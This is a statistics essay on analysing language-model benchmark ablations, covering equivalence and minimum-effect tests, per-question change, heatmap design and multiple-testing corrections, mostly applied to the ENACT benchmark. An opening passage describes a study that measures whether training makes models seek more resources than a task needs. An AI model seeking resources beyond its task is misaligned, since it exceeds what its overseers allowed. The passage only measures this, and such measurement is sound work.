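In 2020, Dallas Card and colleagues concluded that underpowered experiments were common in natural language processing. A more recent example is *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which measured whether further training made models behave worse, such as by seeking more resources than a task needed. Kaplan used 30 questions about such self-interest, each in six wordings, and resampled whole questions so that the wordings didn't count as independent evidence.

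The smallest change the test could detect depended heavily on the model. It was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning switched on, which gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. On the same questions, it was about 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the desired answer about 63% of the time. On a separate set of 35 harmful requests, with no alternative wordings, it was 11 to 23 points.

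Changes in rare behaviors take far more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehavior rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A difference of half a percentage point would count as small by most cutoffs, but here the rate more than doubles.

Kaplan's preliminary run may also show how a noisy first result exaggerates an effect. Self-interest answers fell by about 18 points, with an interval from about 7 to 30. Kaplan chose that behavior for the main study because it had shown one of the clearest changes. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points.

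Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove every limit on detecting small changes. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model on different rented servers, its score varied by up to about 3 points. Kaplan therefore advises against treating a difference of that size between runs on different servers as a real change. This cutoff is based on variation between servers, so it doesn't show whether a 3-point change would matter.

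### Showing that a change is small

Wang and colleagues apply their cutoff to the observed Δ, which is an estimate of the true change. In the standard case, a change of condition that has no effect would produce an observed change above 0.05 about 22% of the time. A true drop of 0.08 would produce an observed change below 0.05 about 23% of the time. Readers can therefore infer little about the true change from the label "small" unless the standard error is much smaller than the cutoff.

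An equivalence test can show that the true change lies inside a margin, m. It reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the change is at least as large as m. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests, which researchers abbreviate as TOST:

1. Test whether Δ is significantly above −m.
2. Test whether Δ is significantly below +m.
3. Conclude that the change lies inside the margin only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

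The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two one-sided tests' p-values. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and +m gives the same result at the 5% level. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

Suppose an ablation in the standard case gives a Δ of −0.02, and the margin is 0.05. The lower limit is 0.03 away, or 0.74 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.23. The upper limit is 0.07 away, or 1.73 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. The larger p-value is 0.23, so the test doesn't show equivalence. The 90% interval leads to the same conclusion because it runs from about −0.087 to 0.047, extending past −0.05.

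Even a Δ of exactly zero wouldn't show equivalence within 0.05, because the 90% interval would run from −0.067 to 0.067. An unpaired test needs at least 266 questions per condition before any result could show it. If ENACT's scores resemble the standard case, its data can't support the claim that changing the robot's color alters accuracy by less than 0.05, even though all the observed changes were smaller than that.

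A paired test helps, but with 150 questions and a correlation of 0.5, it could still show equivalence only if Δ were within 0.003 of zero. The table gives the number of questions needed for 80% power with a standard deviation of 0.35.

| Goal | Questions per condition, unpaired | Paired, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a true change of 0.10 | 190 | 95 |
| Detect a true change of 0.05 | 770 | 385 |
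| Show equivalence within 0.10, if the true change is zero | 210 | 105 |
| Show equivalence within 0.05, if the true change is zero | 840 | 420 |
| Show equivalence within 0.05, if the true change is 0.02 | 1,680 | 840 |
| Show equivalence within 0.02, if the true change is zero | 5,250 | 2,620 |

A small but real change makes equivalence much harder to show, because the estimate is then closer to one edge of the margin. In one analysis from *The Organization of Inference*, the estimated difference was −10 points and the margin was 10, so the estimate was exactly on the edge and the equivalence p-value was 0.500.

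ENACT has enough questions for a larger test, but they all come from the same 29 recordings. The full benchmark has about 560 questions for each task and length, or 1,680 per task at the three lengths used in the ablations. Suppose the baseline and variant scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the differences between them have a correlation of 0.2 within a recording. The 90% interval would then extend at least 0.049 on either side of Δ, regardless of the number of questions. Showing equivalence within 0.05 for new activities would require more recordings.

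### Equivalence tests in practice

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) studied ways to run a model more cheaply, using another language model as a judge to rate each answer from 1 to 7. Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 rating points before the main run because this was the resolution of the pilot studies and was smaller than any effect the judge had marked as noticeable in them.

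Kaplan compared seven conditions with the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on the same 220 prompts. Four were equivalent to it within 0.3 points. One of these four stored the model's weights as 4-bit numbers, and its average rating differed from the original's by 0.01. The other three conditions were significantly worse, including a 3-bit version that scored 0.70 points lower.

The results for separate subjects are less certain because most had only 40 prompts. On Chinese prompts, the 4-bit version lost 0.16 points, with a 90% interval from about −0.38 to 0.06. The interval includes zero and extends below −0.3, so the result shows neither a loss nor equivalence. Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit version was "indistinguishable from full precision at 0.3 rating points in every test domain". That is too strong for the Chinese prompts, and the study itself explains clearly why a non-significant result doesn't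 show equivalence.

A change can also be statistically significant and lie inside the margin. Kaplan tested a technique in which a smaller model drafts text and the full model checks it, using a strict rule that in theory leaves answer quality unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B, ratings fell by 0.14 points (95% interval −0.27 to −0.01). The drop was significant, but an equivalence test showed that it was within 0.3 points of zero. Kaplan could not determine the cause.

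In the later study of behavior, Kaplan used reference margins of 5 percentage points and 0.3 rating points, but notes that neither was fixed before the measurements. Kaplan therefore reports the smallest range around zero that contains each 90% interval and leaves readers to judge whether it is narrow enough. One model trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful was within 3 points of a model trained only on correct advice when its reasoning was switched on, but 30 points worse when it was switched off. An equivalence result therefore applies only to the conditions the researcher tested.

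*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports the narrowest margin that its data support. It has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. In a paired version of the standard case with 11,000 questions, a change of 0.7 points would be significant.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins "exclusion bounds" because they rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are unimportant. One of its replications, with 33 observations, found a change of −0.08 standard deviations and could exclude only changes larger than 0.43, so the study rightly treats the result as inconclusive. By the same method, the earlier example with a Δ of −0.02 would exclude changes larger than 0.087. ENACT could report a bound like this for every cell without running the model again.

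The two one-sided tests can be either Welch's tests or paired tests. *Response drift across frontier large language models* uses Welch's test on 62 question-level values per model. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses paired tests for its main results and unpaired tests as a check, and the conclusions are consistent. Paired tests require recording answers so that they can be matched across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* kept the individual answers for each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could test equivalence only on the averages of three runs. It describes the result as suggestive, pending a paired test on the 5,000 separate problems.

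Many existing comparisons are too small to show either a difference or equivalence. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and tested each for a difference and for equivalence within 2 points. The tests showed neither in 69% of the comparisons from an older archive of community models and 78% of those from a newer set of company releases.

Singh also calculates how many questions an equivalence test needs, but the formula underestimates the number. It uses 0.84 standard errors for 80% power, as in a test for a difference. When the true change is zero, an equivalence test can fail on either side, so each side can have only a 10% chance of failure, which requires 1.28 standard errors. Singh's sample sizes give about 60% power and should be about 39% larger. The typical requirement for MMLU with a 2-point margin rises from 2,164 questions to about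 3,000, and the requirement for the standard case with a margin of 0.05 rises from 606 to 840.

### Showing that a change is larger than the cutoff

A minimum-effect test swaps the hypotheses of an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the true change is no larger than the margin, and its alternative is that the change is larger. An ordinary significance test is the special case with a margin of zero. The minimum-effect test is significant when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely outside the margin.

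ENACT's high camera lowered forward accuracy by 0.13. In the standard case, the 90% interval runs from about −0.197 to −0.063, so all of it is below the −0.05 cutoff. The drop is 1.98 standard errors beyond that cutoff, for a p-value of about 0.024. This would support a stronger claim than Wang and colleagues make, namely that the true drop is larger than their cutoff for a small change.

For inverse questions, the same camera lowered accuracy by 0.06, with a 90% interval for the change of about −0.127 to 0.007. The observed drop is larger than the 0.05 cutoff, but the interval includes both −0.05 and zero, so the true drop may not be.

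In the standard case, an observed change has to exceed about 0.117 to pass the minimum-effect test with a margin of 0.05, and 80% power requires a true change of about 0.15. A paired test with a correlation of 0.5 lowers these values to about 0.097 and 0.12.

### Small averages and changed answers

A model's answers can change even when a precisely measured Δ is zero, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those, the two models got different questions right. Across all the comparisons, the median share of questions whose result changed was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points.

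Some of these changes are prediction noise. To separate noise from lasting changes, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted the reliable change index, which psychologists introduced in 1991 to judge whether an individual patient's improvement was larger than the measurement error. Cacioli applied it to individual questions. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, which gave an accuracy for every question. The index is

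RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S_diff

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new models' accuracies on the question, and S_diff is an estimate of the standard error of their difference. Cacioli calls a change reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

To estimate S_diff, Cacioli split each model's ten answers to each question into two random halves and measured how well the two halves' accuracies agreed. The smallest reliable change was 0.167 for the Llama models and 0.107 for the Qwen models. Accuracy over ten answers moves in steps of 0.1, so for both groups of models a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers to count as reliably changed.

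| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably got worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Median size of a reliable change | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 both improved in economics and psychology. Llama 3.1 also improved in law but got worse in physics, and Qwen 3 did the opposite. Both average gains would count as small by ENACT's cutoff, but the drop in law might matter to a lawyer choosing between the two Qwen models.

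Cacioli's Llama results need caution because the paper gives two different counts of reliably changed questions, 426 and 591. Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random and found that chance alone would rarely produce more than 229 improvements or 229 losses. Cacioli compares this limit with 321 improvements and 270 losses, but the percentages in the table correspond to only about 220 and 206, both below the limit.

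The index also uses the same standard error for every question. Many of the questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, so their accuracies had almost no noise, which lowers the estimate. For a question that both models answer correctly half the time, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, compared with Cacioli's 0.085 for Llama. The index would label such a question reliably changed about half the time, even with no true change. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise varies between questions and suggests a statistical model that allows for it.

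The Qwen finding is more convincing because half of its reliable changes were 0.9 or larger, meaning the model went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right, or the reverse. Prediction noise over ten answers is very unlikely to produce changes that large.

The same cancellation could occur in ENACT's ablations. If the robot's skin-tone version made 15 questions easier and 15 others harder by the same amount, Δ would be zero, and the heatmap would look the same as if the model had ignored the color. Singh and Cacioli recommend reporting both the change in accuracy and the share of questions whose results changed. Wang and colleagues could calculate this share from scores they already have, but they would need a repeated baseline run to tell how much of it is noise.

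## Reading significance and size in a heatmap

A reader of ENACT's heatmaps can classify every cell twice, as significant or not and as small or not. This gives four possible results.

| | \|Δ\| below 0.05 | \|Δ\| of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant** | There is evidence of a change, but it may be too small to matter | There is evidence of a change, but the true change could still be below 0.05 |
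| **Not significant** | The estimate is small, but the true change may not be | The estimate is large enough to matter, but chance could explain it |

In the standard case of 150 questions per condition and a standard deviation of 0.35, a change has to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. Every significant change is therefore above the 0.05 size cutoff, so the cutoff only divides the non-significant changes into those that are small and those between 0.05 and 0.08.

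When every cell has the same standard error, one of the four combinations of significance and size is impossible. The rule p < 0.05 is then a cutoff on |Δ| at about 1.96 standard errors. The small-change threshold is also a cutoff on |Δ|, and two cutoffs create only three ranges. The number of questions determines which combination is impossible.

| Questions per condition | Smallest significant change | Changes that are significant but small | Changes that are neither significant nor small |
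|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.080 | None | 0.050 to 0.080 |
| 377 | 0.050 | None | None |
| 1,500 | 0.025 | 0.025 to 0.050 | None |
| 4,500 | 0.014 | 0.014 to 0.050 | None |

The last row has about as many questions as the full ENACT benchmark has for one task, but its calculation ignores the dependence among questions from the same recording. With that many questions, a two-point change would be significant, so readers would rely mainly on the size cutoff to tell which detectable changes are large enough to matter. A paired test reaches the crossover with fewer questions, about 190 if the correlation between the baseline and variant scores is 0.5.

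*HistGramBench* (2026), which tests how well models can redraw historical mathematical diagrams as code, reports several differences between models that are significant but small. Of its 15 pairs of models, 14 differ significantly, but only 8 differ by more than 0.14, the difference used in planning the study. The top two models differ by 0.065, and the evidence for that gap is fragile. The adjusted p-value is 0.089, just under the threshold of 0.10, and the gap shrinks to 0.006 when the score includes only facts that a geometric check confirms.

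It is easy to read too much into a non-significant result. In *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, none of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on the tasks that simulate how a structure behaves. These tasks had fewer comparable results than the others, and the paper interprets the outcome as insufficient evidence, not as a sign that the models are equivalent.

### Where ENACT's results fall

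| Result | ENACT settings |
|---|---|
| Significant, not small | GPT-5 mini with aperture 60, aperture 80 and the fisheye lens in both tasks, and with the high camera in the forward task (−0.13) |
| Significant, small | None reported |
| Not significant, not small | GPT-5 mini with the high camera in the inverse task (−0.06) |
| Not significant, small | Both models with changed rendering or robot appearance |

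In their text, Wang and colleagues don't give Δ for the three lens changes, but the p-values roughly indicate its size. In the standard case, a p-value of 0.01 or less requires a change of at least 0.105. The table omits GPT-5 mini's results for aperture 30 and the low camera because the text doesn't give their sizes either.

The rendering variants had small changes and p-values of at least 0.2. In the standard case, a change of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.22, so these two results are nearly the same fact rather than separate reasons to believe that rendering doesn't matter. On the project website, Wang and colleagues call both models "robust to image realism variations", a claim that would need an equivalence test to support it.

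Wang and colleagues note that InternVL3.5-241B's camera results are less significant than GPT-5 mini's, but that |Δ| stays above 0.05 in the settings where GPT-5 mini's drop was significant. In the standard case, any of these changes that isn't significant must have a |Δ| between 0.05 and 0.08. One such result is inconclusive, but several in the same direction are better evidence, and a researcher can test them together.

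If each of the three lens changes lowered InternVL's score by 0.06, and scores under any two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test of one change would give a p-value of about 0.04. The average of the three variants would also differ from the baseline by 0.06, but the standard error of that difference would be only 0.023, giving a p-value of about 0.01. This combined test would support the remark about InternVL much better than the sizes of the individual changes do. Using GPT-5 mini's results to choose the settings is reasonable, but both models answered the same questions, so an unusual sample of questions could affect both sets of results.

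### Testing against the size cutoff

The p-value tests only whether the true change is zero, and the size cutoff applies to the estimated change, so a result that is "significant and not small" can still have a true change of 0.05 or less. If the true change is exactly 0.05, the estimate passes both cutoffs about 23% of the time in the standard case. With 377 or more questions per condition, it passes about half the time, and adding more questions doesn't lower that rate because the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below 0.05.

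A minimum-effect test keeps this error rate at 5%. In the standard case, changes between 0.080 and 0.117 pass both cutoffs but fail that test.

Geneticists ran into this problem when they began to compare the activity of thousands of genes at once. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a guide to such analyses, gives an example in which more than 5,000 genes differed significantly between a pregnant and a lactating group. Researchers often shorten such a list by keeping only the genes with large estimated changes. The guide advises against combining a significance cutoff with a size cutoff in this way, because it favors genes with low activity and fails to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

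In 2009, Davis McCarthy and Gordon Smyth proposed a minimum-effect test called TREAT. As *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold* explains, the method calculates the p-value for the value within the size cutoff that is hardest to reject, which makes the test conservative. *Topconfects*, a paper on a related method, gives the formula. In the notation of an ablation, with a size cutoff e, it is

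p(e) = [1 − F((|Δ| − e) / SE)] + [1 − F((|Δ| + e) / SE)]

where F(x) is the probability that a t-distributed value is below x. In the standard case with a cutoff of 0.05, this gives the earlier p-value of 0.024 for ENACT's drop of 0.13, and about 0.41 for the drop of 0.06.

A researcher can also solve the formula for the largest cutoff that the result still passes. For the drop of 0.13, this cutoff is about 0.063, so the data support a true drop of at least six points. *Topconfects* ranks genes by such bounds, adjusted for the number of genes. The same approach would suit a heatmap because it combines size and uncertainty in one number, measured in points of accuracy. The drop of 0.06 would have no such bound, since it isn't significantly different from zero.

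### The volcano plot problem

Geneticists often apply the two cutoffs by eye on a volcano plot, which shows the estimated change horizontally and the strength of the evidence vertically. The genes in the two upper corners look the most promising. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman (2021), in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots*, showed that selecting genes this way can inflate the false discovery rate. An estimated change can be large because the true change is large or because the measurement is noisy, so a false positive is more likely to pass the size cutoff if its gene is noisy.

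Ebrahimpoor and Goeman simulated 20,000 genes, with 1,000 repetitions for each combination of settings. They first used a standard correction to hold the false discovery rate below 5% for the full list of significant genes. They then selected only the genes with the largest estimated changes, and the false discovery rate in this subset was often higher. It was highest when they selected only the gene with the largest estimate. The problem was more severe when unaffected genes tended to be noisier than affected ones, and mostly absent in the opposite case.

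The same thing can happen in a heatmap if some cells have far fewer questions than others. Suppose 40 cells have 50 questions per condition and no true change, and 10 cells have 1,500 questions and a true change of 0.04. On average, 2 of the 40 will be significant by chance, along with about 9 of the 10, so roughly a fifth of the significant cells are false positives. If we then keep only the significant cells with |Δ| above 0.05, both false positives remain, because a change has to exceed about 0.14 to be significant with 50 questions. Only about 2 of the real changes remain, so nearly half of the selected cells are false positives. TREAT with a cutoff of 0.05 would select fewer than one cell on average, which is appropriate because none of the true changes is that large.

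In ENACT's heatmaps, selecting changes by size is much less likely to favor noisy cells. Every setting uses the same number of questions, and scores between 0 and 1 can't differ greatly in their spread, so the standard errors are similar. When they are equal, the largest estimated changes also have the smallest p-values.

There is also evidence for using both cutoffs. *aFold*, a paper on another method for gene data, examined two groups of genes with too many false positives. Adding a size cutoff to the p-value cutoff lowered the measured false discovery rate in both groups to 5%. In one group, a stricter p-value cutoff alone raised the rate. The paper attributes many false positives in such data to underestimated variances, which a stricter p-value cutoff can't correct.

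Benchmarks have a similar weakness, because the standard error doesn't include shifts that affect a whole run. With the two-point random shifts considered earlier, 5,000 questions per condition and no true change, Welch's test is significant about 64% of the time. Also requiring |Δ| > 0.05 lowers this to about 9%, and TREAT lowers it to about 4%. A size cutoff therefore helps protect against small errors that the p-value doesn't account for, though testing against the cutoff, as TREAT does, works better.

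### Significant changes are often overestimates

Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the true change. In 2014, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named this a type M error, for magnitude. They called a significant estimate in the wrong direction a type S error, for sign.

The table shows how large the exaggeration is in the standard case.

| True change | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration |
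|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 0.097 | 4.8 times |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.103 | 2.1 times |
| 0.08 | 50% | 0.112 | 1.4 times |
| 0.11 | 77% | 0.126 | 1.1 times |

The true change in the last row is more than five times that in the first, but the average significant estimate is only about 30% larger. A significant change of about 0.10 is therefore weak evidence of how large the true change is. When the true change is 0.02, about 9% of the significant estimates have the wrong sign.

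ENACT's drop of 0.13 is well above the significance cutoff, but it could still be an overestimate. If the true drop were 0.08, an estimate of 0.13 or more would occur about 11% of the time. How much to reduce the estimate depends on how large such changes usually are. If true changes in similar ablations were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best estimate of this drop would be about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it would be about 0.11. Nobody has measured this distribution for camera changes, so both figures are only illustrative.

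The exaggeration comes from selecting results by their significance. ENACT's heatmaps avoid it by including every setting, but a summary that quotes only the significant cells brings it back. Repeating the significant settings on new questions would give estimates without this bias.

### What the colors mean

In ENACT's heatmaps, darker red means a smaller p-value. The color therefore depends on the size of the change, the spread of the scores and the number of questions. Since the number of questions is the same for every setting, the darkest cells should usually have the largest changes. But the color doesn't show the direction of a change, so a large gain would look as red as a large drop. The sign of Δ shows the direction, and the captions include an instruction to check it.

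Coloring by p-value causes more trouble when the standard errors differ. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) ran Welch's test on every pair of 16 models for each of several benchmarks and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. Their heatmaps show significant differences in green, borderline ones in yellow and non-significant ones in red. Red therefore means weak evidence here, whereas dark red in ENACT means strong evidence.

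Sassella and colleagues say clearly that the color shows confidence in a difference and not its size. They also order the models by score, so that readers can see which of two models did better. The published scores show how far confidence and size can diverge:

| Benchmark | EngGPT2 | Other model | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Color by their rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITALIC, with step-by-step reasoning | 68.3% | Qwen3-4B, 71.4% | 3.1 points | 0.6 | Green |
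| MMLU-Redux, humanities | 72.5% | Velvet-14B, 60.4% | 12.1 points | 6.5 | Red |

The red cell may also be a mistake. Sassella and colleagues report a standard error of 4.4 points for EngGPT2's humanities score, but they list 1,208 questions in that group. For a score of 72.5% on that many questions, the usual formula gives 1.3 points. A standard error of 4.4 is close to what 100 questions would give, so the software may have reported a typical error for one subject rather than for the whole group. With the smaller standard errors, the gap of 12.1 points would be more than six standard errors from zero and clearly green. Readers can't notice this from the heatmap alone, because it shows neither the gap nor its standard error.

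Coloring cells by significance also becomes uninformative when nearly every difference is significant. On RULER, a test of how well models handle long inputs, Qwen3-8B scored 91.0% at the longest setting, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.3% and Velvet-14B scored 0%. Qwen3-8B's leads of about 4 points over Llama-3.1-8B and 91 points over Velvet-14B would both be green.

Bold type and stars can mislead in the same way. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Gehlot, Rapberger et al., 2025) compares two neural networks that predict which assumptions in a formal argument are acceptable. It bolds the best score only if it is significantly better than the next. The best accuracy is bold on the largest test set, where it leads by 0.007 (p = 0.001), but not on the smallest, where it leads by 0.016 (p = 0.585). The reported t-values match a test that treats ten bootstrap resamples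 as ten observations. Correcting this mistake raises the p-value for the largest test set to about 0.23.

### Showing size and uncertainty together

Alternatively, color can represent Δ, with one hue for gains and another for drops, while a separate mark shows the uncertainty. The largest estimated changes then have the strongest colors. A cell with few questions can have a strong color purely by chance, so without the uncertainty mark, readers may mistake noise for a real change.

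Some recent papers show both the size of each difference and its significance in a table. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models on MMLU. It lists the gap between each neighboring pair with its adjusted p-value and shades the three gaps that are not significant. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026), which studies a way to improve vision-language models, prints the change in accuracy for 45 combinations of model and benchmark and stars the significant changes. The stars aren't adjusted for the number of cells, so they mark more changes than the adjusted tests support, but readers can still see the size of every change, including those without a star.

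Experiments with readers give some support to showing the size of an effect prominently. In 2016, Blakeley McShane and David Gal gave researchers a description of a study in which one group of patients had lived longer on average than another. They asked which group of patients in the study had lived longer on average, which doesn't depend on the p-value. Many more researchers answered wrongly when the description gave a p-value of 0.27 than when it gave 0.01.

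How a chart shows uncertainty also affects how people read it. In 2020, Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman found that people overestimated the benefit of a treatment when error bars showed uncertainty about the average instead of the spread of individual outcomes. In 2018, Michael Correll, Dominik Moritz and Jeffrey Heer proposed a palette for colored maps that uses fewer distinct colors as uncertainty grows. In their experiment, people gave more weight to uncertainty with this palette than with one that showed value and uncertainty independently. None of these studies tested benchmark heatmaps, so they are only indirect evidence of how readers would interpret ENACT's.

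For an ablation, a simple version would color each cell by Δ, print the estimate with its 95% interval, and fade the color when the interval includes zero. In the standard case, the forward cell for the high camera would show −0.13 (−0.21 to −0.05), and the inverse cell −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02). The wide overlap between the intervals would discourage readers from treating the results as opposites.

### Comparing two cells

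The effects in two cells don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other isn't, as Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained in 2006. In one of their examples, two studies estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is clearly significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of about 14, which isn't significant.

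The high camera in ENACT is a similar case. Its effect on GPT-5 mini was significant in the forward task and not in the inverse task, which might suggest that camera height matters only for sorting images. To test this claim, a researcher has to compare the two changes directly:

t = (Δ_forward − Δ_inverse) / √(SE_forward² + SE_inverse²)

The difference is −0.13 − (−0.06) = −0.07. In the standard case, each change has a standard error of 0.040, so the difference has a standard error of 0.040 × √2 = 0.057. This gives t = −1.22 and a p-value of about 0.22. Even if paired analysis with a correlation of 0.5 reduced the standard error of each change to 0.029, the p-value would be about 0.08. The data therefore don't establish whether height affects the two tasks differently, since the unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.18 to 0.04.

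Comparing two changes takes more data than measuring one, because both estimates contribute noise. Detecting a true difference of 0.07 between the two tasks' changes with 80% power would take about 780 questions per condition in each task, twice as many as detecting a single change of that size. The formula does not account for ENACT's forward and inverse questions coming from the same 29 recordings. A researcher could allow for this by calculating the camera's effect on each task within each recording, subtracting one effect from the other, and testing whether the mean of the 29 differences differs from zero.

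Comparing two variants of the same task is easier. Finding that only aperture 60 differs significantly from the baseline isn't enough to support the claim that GPT-5 mini tolerates aperture 30 but not aperture 60. Both changes are measured from the same baseline, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the researcher can run the test directly on the aperture 30 and aperture 60 scores. The standard error in the standard case is then 0.040 instead of 0.057.

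The same issue arises in audits for unfair treatment of people with particular combinations of attributes. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested several ways of finding interactions, which are combinations whose effect differs from the sum of the attributes' separate effects. One method flags a combination if adding a second attribute moves a model's answers further than the first attribute did alone. This can happen even when the separate effects simply add up. In simulated data with no interactions, the method gave false positives in every dataset. When the data did contain interactions, only about 1% of the combinations it flagged were real ones.

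## Reporting many p-values at once

A heatmap of p-values shows the results of dozens of tests, each with its own chance of a false positive. ENACT compares twelve variants with the baseline in two tasks, which makes 24 tests for GPT-5 mini and 24 more for InternVL3.5-241B. If each of the three step lengths has its own test, the total is 144. ENACT evaluates each p-value separately and doesn't mention any adjustment for the number of tests.

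If no variant had any effect and every test had a false positive rate of 5%, 24 tests would produce 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false positives on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, if the tests were independent. With all 48 tests, the average would be 2.4 and the chance would be 91%.

ENACT's real error rates may be quite different, because its p-values don't account for pairing or clustering. In the standard case of 150 questions per condition and a standard deviation of 0.35, the earlier estimates of the false positive rate ranged from 0.6% without clustering to 9% with strong clustering. The 24 tests would then give between about 0.1 and 2 false positives on average. Adjusting for the number of tests can't correct either problem, because the adjustment assumes the p-values are correct.

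### What a shared baseline does

The tests are not independent, because every variant in a task is compared with the same baseline, and a baseline that scores well by chance lowers all twelve values of Δ.

Write V₁ and V₂ for the mean scores of two variants and B for the baseline's mean score. Suppose all three have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ. Then

Cov(V₁ − B, V₂ − B) = ρσ² − ρσ² − ρσ² + σ² = (1 − ρ)σ²

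Each change has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ², so the correlation between the two changes is 1/2, whatever ρ is.

This dependence makes false positives cluster, but their average number stays at 1.2 because averages add up whether or not the tests are related. The chance of at least one false positive falls from 46% to 32% among the twelve tests for one task, and from 71% to 54% among all 24 if the two tasks are independent of each other. In studies with at least one false positive, the average number rises from 1.7 to 2.2, and false positives within a task usually point in the same direction.

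*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests gave a false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 repeats, compared with the 26.5% expected if the tests were independent.

A lucky baseline could have produced all three of ENACT's lens changes, so they are not three independent confirmations of a camera effect. However, a lucky baseline would also have made the new renderings and robot colors look harmful, and those changes were all small, so it is an unlikely explanation for the lens results.

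### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If the family-wise error rate is held at 5%, 95% of studies will have no false positives. A 5% false discovery rate is more lenient because it allows, on average, about one false positive among 20 significant results.

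*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the false discovery rate because its analysis is exploratory, and missing an effect may be worse than reporting a false lead that someone can check later.

The false discovery rate is an average over many possible studies, so it doesn't limit the errors in any one study. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) treats 5% as a limit on the expected share of errors among however many results turn out significant, which is slightly too strong. If no variant has any effect, every significant result is false, and controlling the false discovery rate only ensures that at most 5% of such studies have any significant results.

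### Three adjustments, step by step

Suppose an ablation produces eight p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60. Six of them are below 0.05.

The Bonferroni adjustment divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cutoff of 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. Only the p-values 0.001 and 0.004 fall below it. The adjustment controls the family-wise error rate under any kind of dependence between the tests, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

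Sture Holm published a less strict procedure in 1979. The researcher sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with 0.05 / (m − k + 1), and stops at the first failure:

1. 0.001 is below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, so it is significant.
2. 0.004 is below 0.05 / 7 = 0.00714, so it is significant.
3. 0.008 is below 0.05 / 6 = 0.00833, so it is significant.
4. 0.012 is above 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so it is not significant, and neither is anything after it.

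Holm's procedure finds every result that Bonferroni's finds and sometimes more, while also keeping the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose five of the eight variants have no effect. Holm's procedure can pass at most three real effects before it reaches the first of these five, so the cutoff at that point is at most 0.05 / 5. The chance that any of the five has a p-value that low is at most 5%. There is little reason to use Bonferroni's procedure, except that a reader can apply it without sorting the p-values.

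The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most k × 0.05 / m, and counts the k smallest p-values as significant. Here the fifth p-value, 0.03, is below 5 × 0.05 / 8 = 0.03125. The sixth, 0.04, is above 0.0375, and the last two are also above their thresholds, so five results are significant.

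Eight tests with no true effects would produce about 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 p-values at or below the cutoff of 0.03. The study has five, so an estimated 0.24 / 5 = 4.8% of them are false positives. At a cutoff of 0.04, the same calculation gives 0.32 / 6 = 5.3%, which is too high.

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05:

| Unadjusted p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
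|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
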